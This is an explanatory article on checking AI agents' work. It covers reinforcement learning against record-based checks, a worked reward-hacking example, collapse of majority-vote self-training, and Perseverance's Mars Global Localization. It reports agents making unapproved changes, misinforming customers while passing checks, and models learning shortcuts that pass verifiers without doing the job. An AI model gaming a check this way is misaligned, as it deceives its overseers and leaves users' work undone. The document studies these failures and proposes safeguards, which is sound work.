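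GPT-5 was also the judge that checked for violations, including in its own runs. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline cases it had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. Few of the flags were therefore false, but this doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. The method also counts every violation equally, so a slightly misstated rule disqualifies a run just as an unauthorized refund does.

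### Training an agent on the check

Besides using the check to select among results, developers can use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes doing this with ThinkingBox, the business-task environment that grades agents by the records they leave behind. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives further details.

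In one task, a traveler wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, a change that requires a manager's approval. The open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After training on other tasks, it left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts, and every record was correct in 19 of them.

The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task eight times. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it doesn't, and the method compares each reward with the average of the eight. If five attempts pass, the average is 0.625, so training makes the five passing attempts more likely and the three failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Microsoft therefore chose 187 training tasks that the model sometimes passed and sometimes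 failed.

| Result on the 507 benchmark tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The model mainly became more consistent at tasks it could already do. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain, because the paper reports the untrained model's all-20 rate as 10.93%, or about 55 tasks, instead of 38. None of the benchmark tasks appeared in the training, but the training and benchmark tasks have the same design, and Microsoft hasn't tested the trained model in unrelated settings.

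Checking the records was necessary because 67% of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models looked complete. In these attempts, the agent had changed something, its last tool call returned no explicit error, and its closing message indicated completion. About a third of all attempts succeeded. If Microsoft had rewarded every attempt that looked complete, at most 44% of the rewarded attempts would have been right, by the formula for retries.

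In 477 of the 507 benchmark tasks, the check covers only records, so an agent can misinform the customer and still pass. Microsoft used the same kind of check for training and warns that such a reward covers only what the check requires. A corrupt success would therefore earn the full reward if the records were right. Neither publication reports whether the trained model misinforms customers more often than it did before training.

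### Why the damage can appear late

Training can make a model exploit a small gap in a check much more often. Suppose the model's honest work passes the check 60% of the time, but in one attempt in 1,000 it takes a shortcut that always passes without doing the job. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies the odds of a behavior by $e^{0.1r}$, where $r$ is its average reward. The odds of the shortcut relative to honest work then grow by a factor of $e^{0.04}$, or about 4%, per step.

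After 50 steps, the model takes the shortcut in 0.7% of attempts, which a developer might easily overlook. After 250 steps, it takes the shortcut in 96% of attempts. By then, the pass rate has risen from 60% to 98%, while the share of jobs actually done has fallen below 3%. Real training also improves honest work, which slows the shift, or prevents it if honest work starts passing the check as often as the shortcut does. But a rising reward in a short trial gives little assurance about a longer one.

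Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses. One safeguard is to have a second check that isn't used for training, such as human review of a random sample, and to stop training if results on that check get worse while the reward keeps rising. If developers later train on the second check too, they need another check that isn't used for training.

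### Learning without an answer key

Some developers try to do without an external check or a known correct answer. The model answers a question many times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that gave it.

Training a model toward its own majority answer can raise accuracy even though it adds no information about any single question. Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 30 it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 70% of the time. Its average accuracy is 51%. After training, it always gives its most common answer, so its accuracy rises to 70%, but it no longer gets any of the other 30 questions right.

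By the same reasoning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct could raise its accuracy on Iyengar's MATH problems from 27% to about 43% by always giving its most common answer. A model can exceed this limit if what it learns on one question helps with another, because its later votes become more accurate. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported this in *TTRL*, where they trained models on unlabeled test questions. Their method more than doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model, on a difficult mathematics competition.

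The model's confidence can replace the vote. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for how strongly it favored particular next words over the alternatives. On math benchmarks, this worked about as well as training with correct answers.

Gains from training on majority votes need to be compared with gains from a meaningless reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a math benchmark rose by about 27 points with majority-vote rewards, 29 with correct-answer rewards, and 21 with random rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families. Much of this model's improvement may therefore come from habits it already had, which training brought out, so results from Qwen models alone are weak evidence that the votes taught it anything.

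A model trained on its own majority vote can learn to pursue agreement instead of correct answers. If it gives the same answer to every question, it always agrees with itself and earns the maximum reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that majority-vote training first improved a model's reasoning, but that performance suddenly collapsed with prolonged training as the model learned to maximize the reward.

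Collapse is more likely when the questions are so hard that the most common answer is usually wrong, and when training continues after the gains have ended. Taking the votes once, before training starts, removes the reward for giving one answer to everything, but any mistakes in those votes are never corrected. Zhao, Kang and colleagues observed that a model in training can learn to raise a frozen model's confidence score without answering better, so that score is not a safe substitute for votes. A small set of questions with known answers, kept out of training, would at least show when to stop training.

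An agent may also get the same false report from a tool in every attempt. If the report is about a payment, a majority vote would reward the attempts in which the agent believed the report and penalize the one in which it checked the bank account.

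## What did it take to close the loop on a Mars rover?

When every attempt relies on the same false report, an agent needs an independent reference to correct it. One example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater on Mars in February 2021. For five years, its estimate of its position got worse during each drive, and people on Earth had to correct it. In February 2026, the rover began correcting the estimate itself by comparing its surroundings with a map.

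### Why small errors add up

Mars has no satellite navigation, so the rover estimates its position by adding up its movements. Counting wheel turns isn't enough because wheels slip in sand, so the rover uses visual odometry. It takes pictures every meter or so, finds the same rocks and other features in successive pictures, and calculates from their shift how far it has moved.

This closes the loop on slippage but not on position. Each measurement covers only the movement since the last picture, so any error in it carries over into every later position. For example, if the rover's heading estimate is off by one degree, after 100 meters the rover will be 1.7 meters to the side of its estimated position. The rover periodically corrects its heading by finding the Sun, but this doesn't remove the position error that has already built up.

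*Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues) describes a drive of 655.8 meters over three Martian days on a single set of instructions. The position uncertainty, the software's estimate of how far off the position might be, grew from zero to 32.92 meters, or 5% of the distance. After a later drive of 159 meters, it was 8.4 meters, also about 5%. The uncertainty therefore seems to grow in proportion to distance, as a bias does, rather than with the square root of distance, as independent random errors do. However, both figures come from the rover's error model, and the actual error can be much smaller. After the 159-meter drive, the correction was only 1.27 meters.

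Visual odometry can also fail altogether. It has worked 99.83% of the time, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), but 34 failures, 42% of the mission's total, happened on one 75-meter stretch of nearly featureless ground in late 2024. The failures cut short the drives on two sols. For the next drive, the planners turned off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 meters. They based this interval on what the rover could recover from, rather than on the resources each check used, because the rover can still free itself after its wheels have turned for 20 meters without moving it forward.

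### Stopping when the position is too uncertain

Perseverance can avoid a rock without knowing its own position on the map, because its cameras show where the rock is relative to the rover. But human planners also mark areas on orbital maps that the rover must stay out of or stay within, and to respect these limits it has to know where it is on the map. To allow for error in the rover's estimated position, its software enlarges every forbidden area and shrinks every permitted one by the current uncertainty.

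Suppose two forbidden areas are 40 meters apart. When the uncertainty is 5 meters, the software widens each area by 5 meters, which leaves a gap of 30 meters. When the uncertainty reaches 20 meters, the gap closes, and the rover has to stop if it can't find another route. If the uncertainty grows by 5% of the distance driven, this happens after 400 meters. *Censible* (Nash, Dwight and colleagues, 2024) shows a real case from sol 385, when the rover attempted a long drive through a narrow corridor and had to end it early.

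The corridor may have been safe, but the software could not confirm this. Uncertainty about its position therefore shortens the rover's drive instead of making it less safe. In the Gemini CLI case, by contrast, nothing limited what the agent could do while it had no confirmation that the new folder existed. The rover's protection works only if the estimated uncertainty is at least as large as the actual error. Otherwise, the rover could drive into a forbidden area that its software placed safely to one side.

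### The human remedy

After each drive, the rover sends a 360-degree panorama to Earth. Mapping experts match it by hand to images from the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, and the team sends back the rover's position along with its next instructions. This can take a day or more, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the mission for NASA.)

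Experts have located Mars rovers this way since 2004. Verma and colleagues explain that earlier rovers typically drove only tens of meters per sol autonomously, so there was little urgency to automate the work. Perseverance has driven 411.7 meters in one sol. Better driving thus made the missing feedback a bigger problem. The team never let the rover go more than three sols without human review, and its longest drive under that limit was 699.9 meters.

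### Matching the ground to the map

The automatic remedy, Mars Global Localization, does roughly what the mapping experts do:

1. The rover finds the Sun to establish which way it is facing. The program then only has to work out how far to shift its position north or south and east or west.
2. The rover takes five pairs of pictures that together cover its surroundings. The two pictures in a pair come from slightly different viewpoints, as with a person's eyes.
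3. The program evens out differences in brightness and uses each pair to calculate how far away each point on the ground is.
4. It projects the points between 3 and 40 meters away onto a grid, which produces an overhead view like the one from orbit. Each cell of the grid is 25 centimeters wide.
5. It compares this view with the orbital map at every position within the search range and chooses the best match.

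Comparing brightness directly works badly because the Sun was in a different place when the orbiter took its pictures. The program therefore applies a modified census transform to both images. It compares each cell with its eight neighbors and records a 1 if the neighbor is at least as bright, a 0 if it is darker, and a blank if data are missing. For example, if a cell has a brightness of 100 and two neighbors have 80 and 130, the program records 0 and 1. Doubling the light would double all three values and leave the record unchanged. However, a shadow that falls on the other side of a rock can still change the record.

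Let $D_r$ be the records for the rover's view and $D_m$ those for the map. The mismatch when the program places the view at map position $(x, y)$ is

$$S(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} H\big(D_m(x+i,\,y+j),\,D_r(i,j)\big),$$

where $H$ counts the comparisons that differ. The modification is that blanks don't count as differences. This matters because rocks hide some of the ground and so does the rover, whose back left an empty patch in the overhead view reproduced in JPL's *Mars Global Localization Pinpoints Perseverance’s Location*. The program adds a smaller penalty for differences in height and picks the position with the lowest total. With a search range of 30 meters in each direction, it has 240 × 240, or 57,600, positions to try.

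In their 2024 paper, Nash and colleagues tested the method on panoramas from 264 earlier stops, using the experts' positions as the right answers. They also tried two standard measures of image similarity.

| Matching method | Average error | Stops placed more than 5 m off |
|---|---|---|
| Census transform and heights | 0.36 m | 0 of 264 |
| Heights without the census transform | 14.17 m | 185 of 264 |
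| Normalized cross-correlation | 24.97 m | 225 of 264 |
| Mutual information | 24.33 m | 216 of 264 |

The largest error with the full method was 1.07 meters. JPL describes the accuracy as about 25 centimeters, which is the most common error in this test but not the average. The experts' positions may be off by half a meter, so the test can't show whether the program is more accurate than the experts. The map the team uploaded for the rover's current region has coarser cells, 50 centimeters wide, and at that resolution the average error in the test was 0.48 meters. All these figures are small compared with an uncertainty of 33 meters.

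The calculation takes about two minutes. Sending the pictures to the processor that performs it takes another 30 minutes, but the rover can do other things in the meantime. The original plan was to run it once per sol, after all driving. If uncertainty grows by 5% of the distance driven, even a record drive of 412 meters would add only about 21 meters, so the true position should still be within the 30-meter search range. A check like this has to come before the drift exceeds the range, because otherwise the search won't include the rover's true position.

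### Checking the new check

A wrong position would be more dangerous than an uncertain one. If the program placed the rover 50 meters from its true location but reported a small uncertainty, the software would shrink the safety margins when the rover most needed them.

This was a serious concern because of the processor. The rover's main computers can withstand radiation but are very slow, so the team used a processor that the rover had used to communicate with Ingenuity, a small helicopter that no longer flies. This processor is a commercial chip of a kind used in smartphones in the mid-2010s, and radiation can change the bits in its memory.

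*A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues) describes the safeguards. Checksums reveal whether a file has changed. The borrowed processor runs the whole calculation at least twice, and one of the main computers compares the results. That computer also limits how far a correction can shift the rover's estimated position and rejects low-confidence matches.

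The team first ran the full process in "shadow mode," in which the rover calculated a new position but didn't use it. On January 24, 2025, two runs produced very accurate positions that differed by 1 millimeter. The rules required identical results, so the main computer rejected them. The rejection was a false alarm about the position, but it led the engineers to a real fault in the processor.

They first suspected that radiation had changed a single bit, but small errors kept appearing in later runs. They then wrote a program that filled a gigabyte of memory with known patterns and read them back after delays of up to 30 seconds. Some memory cells had lost their charge, so a stored 1 became a 0. The first test found 15 such bits, the second 20, and the third 27. JPL gives the total as about 25, while Maimone and colleagues report at least 46.

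The engineers wrote a program that occupies the damaged parts of the memory so that the localization program can't use them. After it ran successfully, three memory tests found no errors. But new weak bits continued to appear, so the team also relaxed the comparison between runs, which now match if their positions and uncertainties differ by no more than 10 centimeters. This sacrifices little accuracy, since the method's average error is already 36 centimeters, and it stops the main computer from rejecting good results that differ by only a millimeter.

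Both runs use the same pictures, map and algorithm, so comparing them couldn't reveal a misaligned map. The comparison with the experts' positions at 264 stops is much better evidence that the algorithm and the maps used there are sound.

The rover first used a result from the process on February 2, 2026, after a 159-meter drive. The first run failed because a picture didn't match its checksum, but the next two gave identical answers. The uncertainty in the rover's position shrank from 8.4 to 1.5 meters, which widened every gap between forbidden areas by nearly 14 meters. On February 16, after a 36-meter drive, two runs agreed immediately and shifted the estimated position by 35 centimeters. JPL describes this as use in regular operations, but the engineers' paper calls the February 2 run a demonstration and describes the integration into daily operations as still under way.

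### Driving since February 2026

Perseverance passed the marathon distance of 42.195 kilometers on June 14, 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). On October 11, it set a record for total distance driven on another world, NASA (2026) announced the next day. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) puts its total at 45.22 kilometers, just ahead of the 45.16 kilometers that the rover Opportunity covered in almost 15 years.

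The distance record is weak evidence of what the new system contributed. The rover had driven most of the distance before February, and about 90% of its driving was already autonomous. Between the marathon and the record, it averaged only about 25 meters a day, so on most days something other than position uncertainty, such as scientific work, must have limited its driving. A better measure would be how far it drives between human reviews. As of mid-February, its longest such drive was still 699.9 meters, set in 2023 or earlier, and Gough doesn't report a longer one.

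Gough quotes Mark Maimone, deputy chief of the robotic operations team, as saying that the newest software also checks the rover's position against orbital maps during a drive. The next obstacle is glare, which forces the rover to park by mid-afternoon if it is driving toward the Sun.

### What software agents lack

Unlike the rover, a software agent can often read the actual state directly, and a list of files is more exact than a match between two blurry images. But the agent often has no fixed reference map. The rover has one because the orbiter photographed the hills independently and driving doesn't change them. An agent that reorganizes a shared calendar changes the records it would check against, and its users' colleagues change them too. A copy saved beforehand can show the original state, but not what the user wanted.

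Software agents also lack a good measure of their uncertainty. The rover's engineers can express the rover's uncertainty in meters and predict how it grows with distance. Language models' stated confidence is a poor substitute because it is often far too high. A harness could instead count the changes an agent has made since its last read-back and allow only reversible actions once the count reaches a limit. This would be much cruder than the rover's rule, because one change to the wrong customer's account can matter more than a hundred correct ones.

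Stopping is also safer for the rover than for some software agents. A parked rover usually loses only time, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave both the old and new copies incomplete.
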